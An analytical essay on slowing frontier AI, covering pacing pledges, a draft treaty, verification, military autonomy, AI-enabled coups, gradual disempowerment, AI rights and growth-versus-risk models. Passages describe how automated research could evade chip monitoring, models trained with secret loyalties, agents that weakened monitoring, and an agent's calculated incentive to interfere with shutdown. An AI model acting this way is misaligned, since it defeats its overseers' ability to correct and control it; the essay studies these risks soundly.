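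In late July, staff of several companies published a related letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures soon after publication, a little under half of them from Anthropic. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

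Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it. The mild wording probably explains why so many people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, but it also means that their signatures do not show support for a slowdown.

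On September 3, Bores, Gounardes and other legislators behind state AI laws called on the laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

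American competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that by September 21 the companies faced an antitrust suit claiming that they had coordinated a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. A legal duty to slow down would avoid this problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

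Agreement between countries is harder still. Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Governments could most easily ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, followed by setting a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a full pause would be the hardest.

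The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and other public figures launched in September 2025, starts with limits that are relatively easy to agree on. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a set of things that AI must never do or be used to do. Its examples include control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy or improve themselves without human authorization, and systems that people can't shut down immediately. With less than a month left before the deadline, the United States and China have exchanged only general statements on these points. One advantage of such red lines over a speed limit is that a country gives up little by accepting them if it never wanted to cross them.

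### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has written out what the most demanding level might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI. The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

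- Above 10²⁴ operations, it would prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and the coalition would monitor the run.
- Below 10²², there would be no restriction.

The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. It would have ruled out some models released by 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be fatal.

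Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at half that rate 16 of them would take roughly two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a hidden cluster of this size could therefore evade the approval rule but could hardly carry out a prohibited run.

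Better algorithms would make these limits less effective over time, as they would Aguirre's caps, so the draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the draft's most intrusive provision and the one that applies most directly to automated AI research.

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks. A reader who puts the chance much lower, or who doubts that decades of delay would solve the problem, will find the drawbacks too great. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist.

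### Checking that others comply

An agreement is of little use to a country that can't tell whether the others are keeping it. Large training runs are the easiest to check because they need so much equipment. Assuming the same speed as before, a run of 10²⁷ operations completed in 100 days would take about 230,000 H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 300 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station. A few companies make nearly all such chips, so governments can track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues propose finding those already sold by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, short-notice inspections and information from whistleblowers.

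Once inspectors have found the chips, they must determine what the chips are being used for. The MIRI draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could report whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, so inspectors would need to visit less often.

This system could miss automated AI research. An agent that designs a training method is an existing model producing text and code, just like an agent that repairs billing software, so a meter on the chip would register both as ordinary use. The experiments can be small, and a company can spread them across many data centers, mixed in with its customers' work. The result may be a few pages of code, which satellites could not detect and a spy could carry out on a memory stick.

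Arms control offers only partial guidance. Amodei has compared a speed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, while nobody outside a data center can measure the rate of self-improvement. It considers the 1963 test ban treaty a better parallel. That treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which were undetectable. Anthropic notes that earlier verification systems took decades to build.

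People working inside AI companies can observe things that outside instruments can't detect. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and could check whether a company had really delayed using a new model for research on its successor. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. The method suits a country whose companies invite the evaluators in, but it is much harder to imagine American evaluators inside a Chinese laboratory, or Chinese evaluators inside an American one.

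Whistleblowers don't need an invitation. Suppose that a secret project breaks an agreement, and each person who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰,

or about 87%. If agents do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is below 10%. Real employees influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but automation does reduce the number of people whose silence a cheat depends on. A whistleblower system would therefore work best if countries built it before research became fully automated.

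This suggests that some limits would be easier to verify than others. Countries could probably verify a ceiling on the largest training runs with methods that already exist or nearly do. To verify a cap on the computing power used for automated research, they would need access to company records. To check whether a person understood and approved a particular change, they would need on-site audits. Amodei himself grants that companies might game limits on the inputs to research.

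### Limits on autonomous weapons

Governments have been negotiating limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts held the last session of its current mandate from August 31 to September 4, 2026. Most of these countries favor banning weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war, and restricting the others by type of target, area and length of operation. These restrictions resemble the budget caps that companies put on AI agents, since both limit what a system can do even if no person approves each action.

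The group decides by consensus, so a single military power can block a binding treaty. Such powers have a strong reason to hesitate, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone that a person controls, whereas a drone that chooses its own target can keep operating without one. The two kinds of drone may differ only in a software setting, so an inspector could count a country's drones without learning how many would wait for a person's decision in a war.

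The United States and China have kept to broader statements. In November 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

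China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks contained the military agreement. Neither government has explained which actions count as "major" or, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, how it would monitor compliance.

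Even perfect compliance with a rule that a human must be involved might leave people with little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people. He also said that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. An officer who approves a strike every 20 seconds satisfies that rule, just as the billing programmer satisfies an approval gate by clicking "yes" to everything.

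Meanwhile, the United States is expanding its use of such weapons. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The plans don't contradict the understanding with China, which leaves minor actions open, but they show how much the word "major" allows both sides to do.

The nuclear statement is probably the more durable of the two, because it covers a few momentous decisions and neither government had much to gain from handing them to a machine. Battlefield autonomy, by contrast, offers an advantage every day of a war. Automated AI research is more like battlefield autonomy. It offers a company or country an advantage every week, and outsiders checking compliance with a limit would have little to count.

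### Whether limits hand over the lead

Opponents of a slowdown argue that only careful developers would obey it, which would leave the most powerful systems with the people least likely to control them. Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because their models are the best defense against attacks that use Chinese ones. Anthropic accepts part of the case against a slowdown, conceding that one could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

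Supporters reply that verification removes the reason to race, because a country that can see its rival has stopped doesn't have to hurry for fear of a secret project. In the race model, checking allowed both companies to keep safety at 0.9. The reply is right where verification works, but verification doesn't cover automated research that inspectors can't recognize, or countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pause by both the United States and China would gain only a couple of years before somebody else caught up, unless the two enforced it worldwide.

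Some critics also question the motives behind proposals to slow AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chips going to China, stronger protection against the theft of models and measures against unauthorized copying of their abilities. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. If Chinese leaders believe that, they will see little reason to join the slowdown. In the United States, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories shut out competitors, and that nobody has proposed a way to hold the regulators accountable.

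A slowdown may shrink the American lead less than its opponents fear, even without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. They learn from American models' answers, published ideas, proven shortcuts and sometimes stolen secrets. If American companies released each model six months later, their Chinese rivals would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Because of the sharing between developers that Burtsev describes, a leader that slows down also slows the developers that depend on it.

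Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more, but by less than the size of the cut suggests, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times. If the United States kept half of its capacity out of research, the other half would still be two and a half times China's total.

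These estimates assume that Chinese developers would remain followers. If the frontier stopped advancing, they might work harder on their own ideas, and leaked American advances would help them just as much as before. The estimates are therefore more convincing for short delays. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up about a fifth of the present American lead of six to seven months, if Chinese laboratories keep catching up throughout. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable would greatly reduce the danger. Even one year is longer than the American lead, so a delay of that length would be much riskier without China's participation.

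## Who holds power when AI systems stay under human command

Developers and governments limit autonomy to keep people in charge of AI, but these limits also affect which people are in charge. A system that acts only on orders adds to the power of whoever gives them. Even if every system stayed obedient, a small group could use AI to take over a country, or most people could lose influence because nobody needed their work. Some researchers doubt that anyone could stay in command of systems far more capable than people.

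### Soldiers and officials who can't refuse

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who orders the army to close parliament depends on officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn a journalist. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. If drones and robots replaced soldiers and obeyed one person, that person would need nobody else's consent. Loyal AI officials could also run surveillance and censorship that human civil servants might resist.

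A senior figure at an AI company might have its models trained to be secretly loyal to him. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, this loyalty could pass from one model to the next and end up in systems that the army buys. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so he wouldn't need to control most of the army's systems.

A small group could also gain an advantage through exclusive access to the most capable models. This would give them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and propagandists, without the risk that employees would tell outsiders about the work.

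A rule that a human must take part in military decisions would not stop such a coup, because the general leading it would satisfy the rule. Requiring approval from several people could stop it. Suppose that each approver has a 30% chance of going along with an unlawful order and a 5% chance of blocking a lawful one, through absence or bad judgment. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

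| Approval needed | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 5% |
| Two out of three | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three | 2.7% | 14% |

Requiring a majority of the three approvers makes the system more dependable but only slightly safer against a coup. Requiring all three is far safer, but it blocks one lawful order in seven, which an army may not accept in wartime. Both results depend on the approvers deciding independently. If the president appoints all three for their loyalty, they will probably agree with one another and with him, so it would be better for a court or legislature to appoint some of them.

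Another safeguard is to build systems that refuse unlawful orders whoever gives them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes a spectrum from AI loyal to its user to AI that serves society as a whole. Systems in between mostly obey but might refuse to break the law or harm others. Refusing gives a system slightly more autonomy, since it decides against a person's wishes. This conflicts with the aim of keeping AI correctable, because a system that accepts correction from anyone in authority will also accept it from a coup leader.

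The conflict is smaller if the system may decline to act but never resists being switched off or retrained. A coup leader could still retrain a system that refused, so retraining would also have to require several people's approval.

Secret loyalties call for earlier checks, in which people inspect what goes into each new model. An approver who sees only individual orders can't tell that a drone will one day ignore them. Comprehension audits would help only partly, since they don't cover a model's hidden tendencies. A plotter would also have trouble hiding his changes from independent reviewers, which is another reason to keep some people involved in automated AI research.

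Some safety measures make exclusive access to powerful AI more likely. A license that keeps a powerful model off the market but lets its developer use it internally makes the public safer from misuse by outsiders but more exposed to misuse by the developer. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share powerful capabilities with several parties, such as different branches of government, so that no group has exclusive access.

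A coup could also make it easier for AI to seize power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily use other people to keep it in check during the coup. If the AI turned out to have its own goals, the plotters would already have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

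People could also lose power even if no AI system disobeys and nobody stages a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people to function. AI threatens this dependence on people first, and losing it weakens the explicit controls.

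The process might begin when a company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors do the same. Workers lose their wages and the power to strike or quit. Governments then collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages. If taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue, a general strike threatens most of its budget, but if they supply only 5%, the government can ignore the strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that get most of their revenue from oil, whose rulers often have little need to please their citizens. Meanwhile, AI produces more of what people read and watch, which affects how they vote and whether they object to these changes.

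No step requires a capable agent with bad intentions, so an off-switch would help little. Each company would have good reasons to keep its own AI running.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, suggests that before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If the people in those teams give up their own judgment, and the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even though a person remained responsible for all of it.

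### Whether required human roles become empty

A government could respond by reserving certain roles for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI's earnings and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. But they expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because whoever ignores them gains an advantage.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a protected role could become meaningless. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive compared with an algorithm, so institutions reduce it. People who deliberate less get worse at it, which makes further reductions look sensible. Eventually nobody can challenge the AI's decisions. This is an argument, not an empirical finding, but its middle step fits the evidence that reviewers of AI-assisted code now leave far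 fewer comments per line.

Influence can shift even if the AI only gives advice. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk gains the power to act as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how fast that happens. Pre-release tests that check whether any single answer could do much harm therefore miss the danger, because an answer that was harmless to a skeptical user may be harmful to one who no longer checks. This also applies to non-agentic AI such as Scientist AI. Even if it kept no memory of earlier questions, the user would remember that its last thousand answers were right and could stop checking.

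Whether a human role stays meaningful probably depends on what kind of decisions the person makes. Suppose a law requires an official to sign every welfare decision that an AI system drafts. With 300 drafts a day, she has about 90 seconds for each, and her managers see every refusal as a delay, so her signature will soon mean little. If a committee of officials and claimants instead sets the eligibility rules once a year and can replace the system's supplier, the AI's speed matters much less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that as automation spreads, human agency may depend less on approving each action than on keeping authority over objectives, operating boundaries and the procedures for stepping in.

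Even the committee could become a formality if its only information about how the rules were working came from the same AI. It would need another source, such as its own caseworkers or a competing system.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The main published reply, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts much of this account for ordinary people but not for the people at the top. If human labor becomes worthless, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. If AI systems were allowed to earn income, governments could tax it. For example, if AI systems received 80% of all income, a 50% tax paid out to people would leave people with 60% of the total. At that tax rate, people would keep at least half of all income however large AI's share grew.

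According to the reply, people with money would also decide which films and ideas found buyers, even if AI made them all. The few dozen people in charge of the leading companies and states could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control and, if so, agree to prevent it. By the reply's estimate, extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as all of humanity losing power while AI reliably does what people intend.

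The economic part of the reply is strong as long as AI can't own property, because it is hard to see how the owners' share could shrink in that case. But it shows only that people as a group would stay rich. Most of them would benefit only if the government still chose to tax the owners, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to lose the incentive to do so.

Owners may also be less secure than they look. David Duvenaud, another author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. English kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. In both cases, though, the power went to other people, so the examples are stronger evidence that an elite can lose its position than that all people can lose power.

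A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* questions whether the few dozen leaders are as free as the reply assumes. Some people close to AI development believe they are serving their nation in a struggle with China, and may overestimate how much they control the process. A leader who thinks stopping means defeat may not stop, even if his advisers are truthful.

The same pressure could make people hand over decisions to AI they don't trust. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written about a year later by one of the paper's authors, compares AI to a button that pays $1 million each time someone presses it, with a 1% chance of destroying the world. Each person has an obvious temptation to press it, but after 69 presses the chance that the world has survived is about one half. Market demand for trustworthy AI doesn't solve this, because most of the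 harm falls on people other than the buyer.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond, with better AI to help. That is a good reason to put more urgent dangers first, but it is less reassuring if the process itself erodes people's ability to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might bring down governments or lead voters to shut data centers long before the process was complete. Such an interruption could preserve people's influence or do great damage of its own.

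Some people who see concentration as the main danger want AI's power spread as widely as possible. One commenter on *Ten different ways* argues that stolen model weights and broken safeguards aren't bad, because they keep AI out of the exclusive control of the rich. Another replies that power is already very uneven and that superintelligence would probably make it more so, no matter who started with a copy. Tolerating stolen weights and broken safeguards would also put dangerous capabilities in the hands of people no inspector could find. Giving courts, legislatures and opposition parties their own capable AI would spread power with much less of that risk.

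### Control Inversion

The disputes so far concern which people AI would strengthen, but Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that it would eventually strengthen none of them. He says that a tool grants power to its user, but that AI will "more and more absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and especially autonomous. Winning a race to superintelligence would then only determine who introduced an uncontrollable power into the world.

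Aguirre defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not keep this level of control over a superintelligence, for three reasons. First, control is adversarial, so it sets people against something faster and more strategic than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would be too fast and complex for people to control meaningfully. Third, competition pushes companies to delegate and to skimp on safeguards.

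The second argument is the most relevant to systems that stay under human command. Aguirre illustrates it with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, and a year of its business takes about a week of her life. If the company brings her one decision a day by its own clock, she gets one roughly every ten minutes of her working day, and more than eight hours pass at the company for every ten minutes she spends thinking.

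In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2025) finds the analogy quite persuasive. He says the company's staff would find well-meaning ways to bypass their chief executive, without anyone having to rebel. They might start by treating her old instructions as covering new cases, then ask her only about matters that can wait. The OpenAI agents that read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring did something similar on a small scale.

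*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the opposite view, that people can keep even very strong AI as a tool. The paper proposes placing AI under direct human control and requiring it, like a lawyer or financial adviser, to be loyal, to be open about what it is doing, and to get informed consent for important decisions. AI forecasts would help people see the long-term consequences of what they approve. The paper grants that automation reduces direct control over specific decisions, but aims to protect control over the pivotal ones.

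Existing institutions give this view some support. Shareholders know far less than the managers they employ and may vote only once a year, but they can usually replace them. This works because auditors, courts and rival managers can understand the business and act as fast as the managers they check. With superintelligent systems, other AI systems would have to fill most of those roles, and they might share the faults of the systems they were checking.

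The slow chief executive can still order a loyal company to stop everything until she wakes up, however fast it runs. The company would obey, and would lose 400 hours to its competitors. The analogy therefore gives strong reason to expect people to lose control of details, but much weaker reason to expect a loyal system to escape shutdown. It mainly shows that control at such speeds would require long halts, which a company in a race would rarely order.

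Clark adds that problems people like Aguirre predicted, such as misaligned behavior, now appear in deployed systems. This is evidence that control takes effort, but it doesn't show that control is impossible, since OpenAI found that its production safeguards could greatly reduce one kind of dangerous behavior. Aguirre allows that formally verified systems, whose properties are mathematically proven, might lead to controlled superintelligence if developers expanded their capabilities slowly and with extreme care. He thinks this would require reversing current practice almost completely.

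### Legal rights as an alternative to strict control

If control is adversarial, one response is to give AI systems less reason to fight, as the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider AI systems whose goals differ from people's. Under present law, people may switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, so it has reason to attack first. People know this, so they have reason to attack even sooner.

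Suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs through trade, by giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without these rights, a system can't rely on a promise of payment, because people can break the promise or confiscate what they paid. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 5 and a surprise attack is no longer the better option. They doubt that protection from cruelty alone would have the same effect, because it would give people less reason to keep their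 side of the bargain.

In this example, trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Attack remains the best response to an expected attack, so each side still has to trust the other. And if the AI could win outright and gain 100 instead of 4, a trading benefit of 2 would make no difference. Even if the AI were better at everything, people could in principle still have something to sell it, since it would gain more by spending its time on other work. But the land and energy that people need might be worth more to it than anything they could offer.

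Property rights might also make shutdown less threatening. Suppose the agent in Thornley's model values continuing to run at 100 and being shut down at 0, and that interfering lowers the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. The agent then gains 0.4 × 100 = 40 by interfering. If its savings kept serving its goals after shutdown, it might value being shut down at 80, and the gain from interfering would fall to 0.4 × (100 − 80) = 8. The agent would still have some incentive to interfere, and a wealthy agent could pay for better ways to do so.

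The most serious objection is that these rights would weaken a main protection against gradual disempowerment. The claim that human owners will stay rich depends on AI not accumulating property, which is why Kulveit and colleagues want to restrict AI ownership. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* includes support for AI rights in its most plausible story of how humanity could lose power, in which people come to accept that a growing share of the economy serves the aims of AI.

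A company might also get around limits on its own wealth by creating a million AI systems that own property and secretly follow its instructions. Some might next demand that AI systems have a right not to be switched off or retrained, and that right would directly remove people's power to correct them.

The proposal therefore makes most sense as a fallback for systems that already have goals of their own and that people can't reliably control. People have nothing to bargain over with a system that lacks such goals, and granting property to a system they can still correct would give up an advantage early.

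### How the limits affect each danger

Nobody has tested these measures against one another, so the comparison below rests on the arguments alone.

| Measure | Seizure of power by a few people | Gradual loss of influence | AI absorbing its operators' power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience to one commander | Makes it easier | Little effect | Helps while the system stays loyal |
| Approval by several independent parties | Helps most if they must be unanimous | Little effect | Helps, but delay encourages workarounds |
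| Refusal of unlawful orders | Helps if no one person can retrain the system | Little effect | Slightly increases the system's independence |
| Human signature on every decision | Little effect if the ruler picks the signers | Helps briefly, then becomes a formality | Fails at high speed |
| Human authority over goals and replacement | Depends on who holds it | Helps if people have independent information | Helps if they are willing to order long halts |
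| Independent review of each new model | Helps against secret loyalties | Little effect | Helps by slowing the growth of capability |
| Ban on AI owning property | Little effect | Protects owners more than workers | Limits AI's resources but leaves a reason for conflict |

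## What limits cost and what the added time is worth

Limits on AI systems can delay or prevent some of the good those systems would do. Driverless cars and an automated prescribing service give some idea of how much, because in both cases a public authority granted autonomy in stages and could watch the results.

### Driverless cars in California

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Yet on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of them had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and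 that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

If the 82% figure holds on freeways, Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes on trips where human drivers would have 100, so a ban that hands those trips back to people would add 82. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, and most were probably on city streets, since the company began driving on California freeways only in November 2025. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, but a good average is weak evidence about a rare failure such as driving toward people working in a closed lane.

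The ban is less disruptive because it covers only freeways. The cars still carry passengers on city streets, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeways could change the length and price of rides.

California's experience also shows how loosening a limit can go wrong. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV pointed out that the November incidents happened despite the earlier corrections. It now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Millions of ordinary freeway miles would be weak evidence of that, because few include a closed lane. A better test would count how often the cars met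 a closure and handled it correctly.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah chose a task where mistakes do less harm. Since October 5, an AI system from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatment there without a doctor writing the prescription. It chooses from eight topical medicines, including creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how oversight of the system loosens.

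| Patients | Physician's check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, after it has gone out |
| Later patients | A sample of at least 10% |

Without the service, many patients would wait or go untreated. In KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist. If a physician takes a day to approve a prescription, that delay is short compared with a 61-day wait. But if the service grew to tens of thousands of patients, having physicians check every prescription would use up the medical time the service was supposed to save.

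The first 100 patients can reveal only fairly common problems. If a treatment harms 3% of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among 100 is about 95%. With 500 patients, a harm that affects 0.6% has the same chance of appearing. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in either group. Samples this small may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but they would be poor evidence of safety for a drug that occasionally kills.

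The number of patients also doesn't show how well the system performs. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must tell the state how often physicians agree with the AI and must report harmful reactions within 24 hours. Good results on these measures would be a better reason to loosen oversight than reaching the 101st patient. Utah has stricter terms for two other companies' health pilots, which need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight.

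California and Utah can both withdraw an AI system's autonomy after a mistake, but nobody could do that after human extinction. The value of limits on the most advanced AI therefore has to be worked out partly in theory.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how long a society should use AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, using AI for T years multiplies each person's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The best T maximizes

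e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today and u is the well-being that a given level of consumption provides.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. Using it for another year raises consumption by 10%, while the added risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% of six times consumption), so the gain is larger. But as people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption, so the loss from the same risk grows. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk (g/δ).

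How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c/c₀) times consumption. This reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich, after 40 years of AI use. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If extra wealth loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2), a year of life is worth 7c/c₀ − 1 times consumption. This reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, after about 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of surviving that long.

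At a yearly risk of 2%, the initial loss of 12% would exceed the gain of 10%, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up". The calculation is useful for showing how much the answer changes with assumptions that nobody can measure well.

### What a limit does in this model

Jones doesn't analyze limits on autonomy, but the formulas can be extended to them. Suppose that society wants to become M times as rich. This takes ln(M)/g years, so the chance of surviving until then is

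M^(−δ/g).

Only the ratio of risk to growth matters. The following calculation uses Jones's 55-fold increase as a fixed target.

| Effect of the limit | Growth | Yearly risk | Years needed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10% | 1% | 40 | 67% |
| Halves growth and risk | 5% | 0.5% | 80 | 67% |
| Halves growth, cuts risk by three-quarters | 5% | 0.25% | 80 | 82% |
| Halves growth, cuts risk by a quarter | 5% | 0.75% | 80 | 55% |

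In Jones's model, a limit that halves both growth and yearly risk leaves the final chance of survival unchanged. The best choice also stays the same, except that it takes 80 years instead of 40. A limit has this effect if it slows everything equally, including the dangerous steps, so in this model it helps only if it cuts risk by a larger proportion than growth. Requiring approval before agents change the training of the next model might do that, but requiring it for every acne prescription almost certainly would not.

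A limit can also make AI worth using. At 10% growth and a 2% risk, Jones's society would refuse AI. If a limit lowered growth to 8% and risk to 1%, the initial gain of 8% would exceed the 6% loss from the risk.

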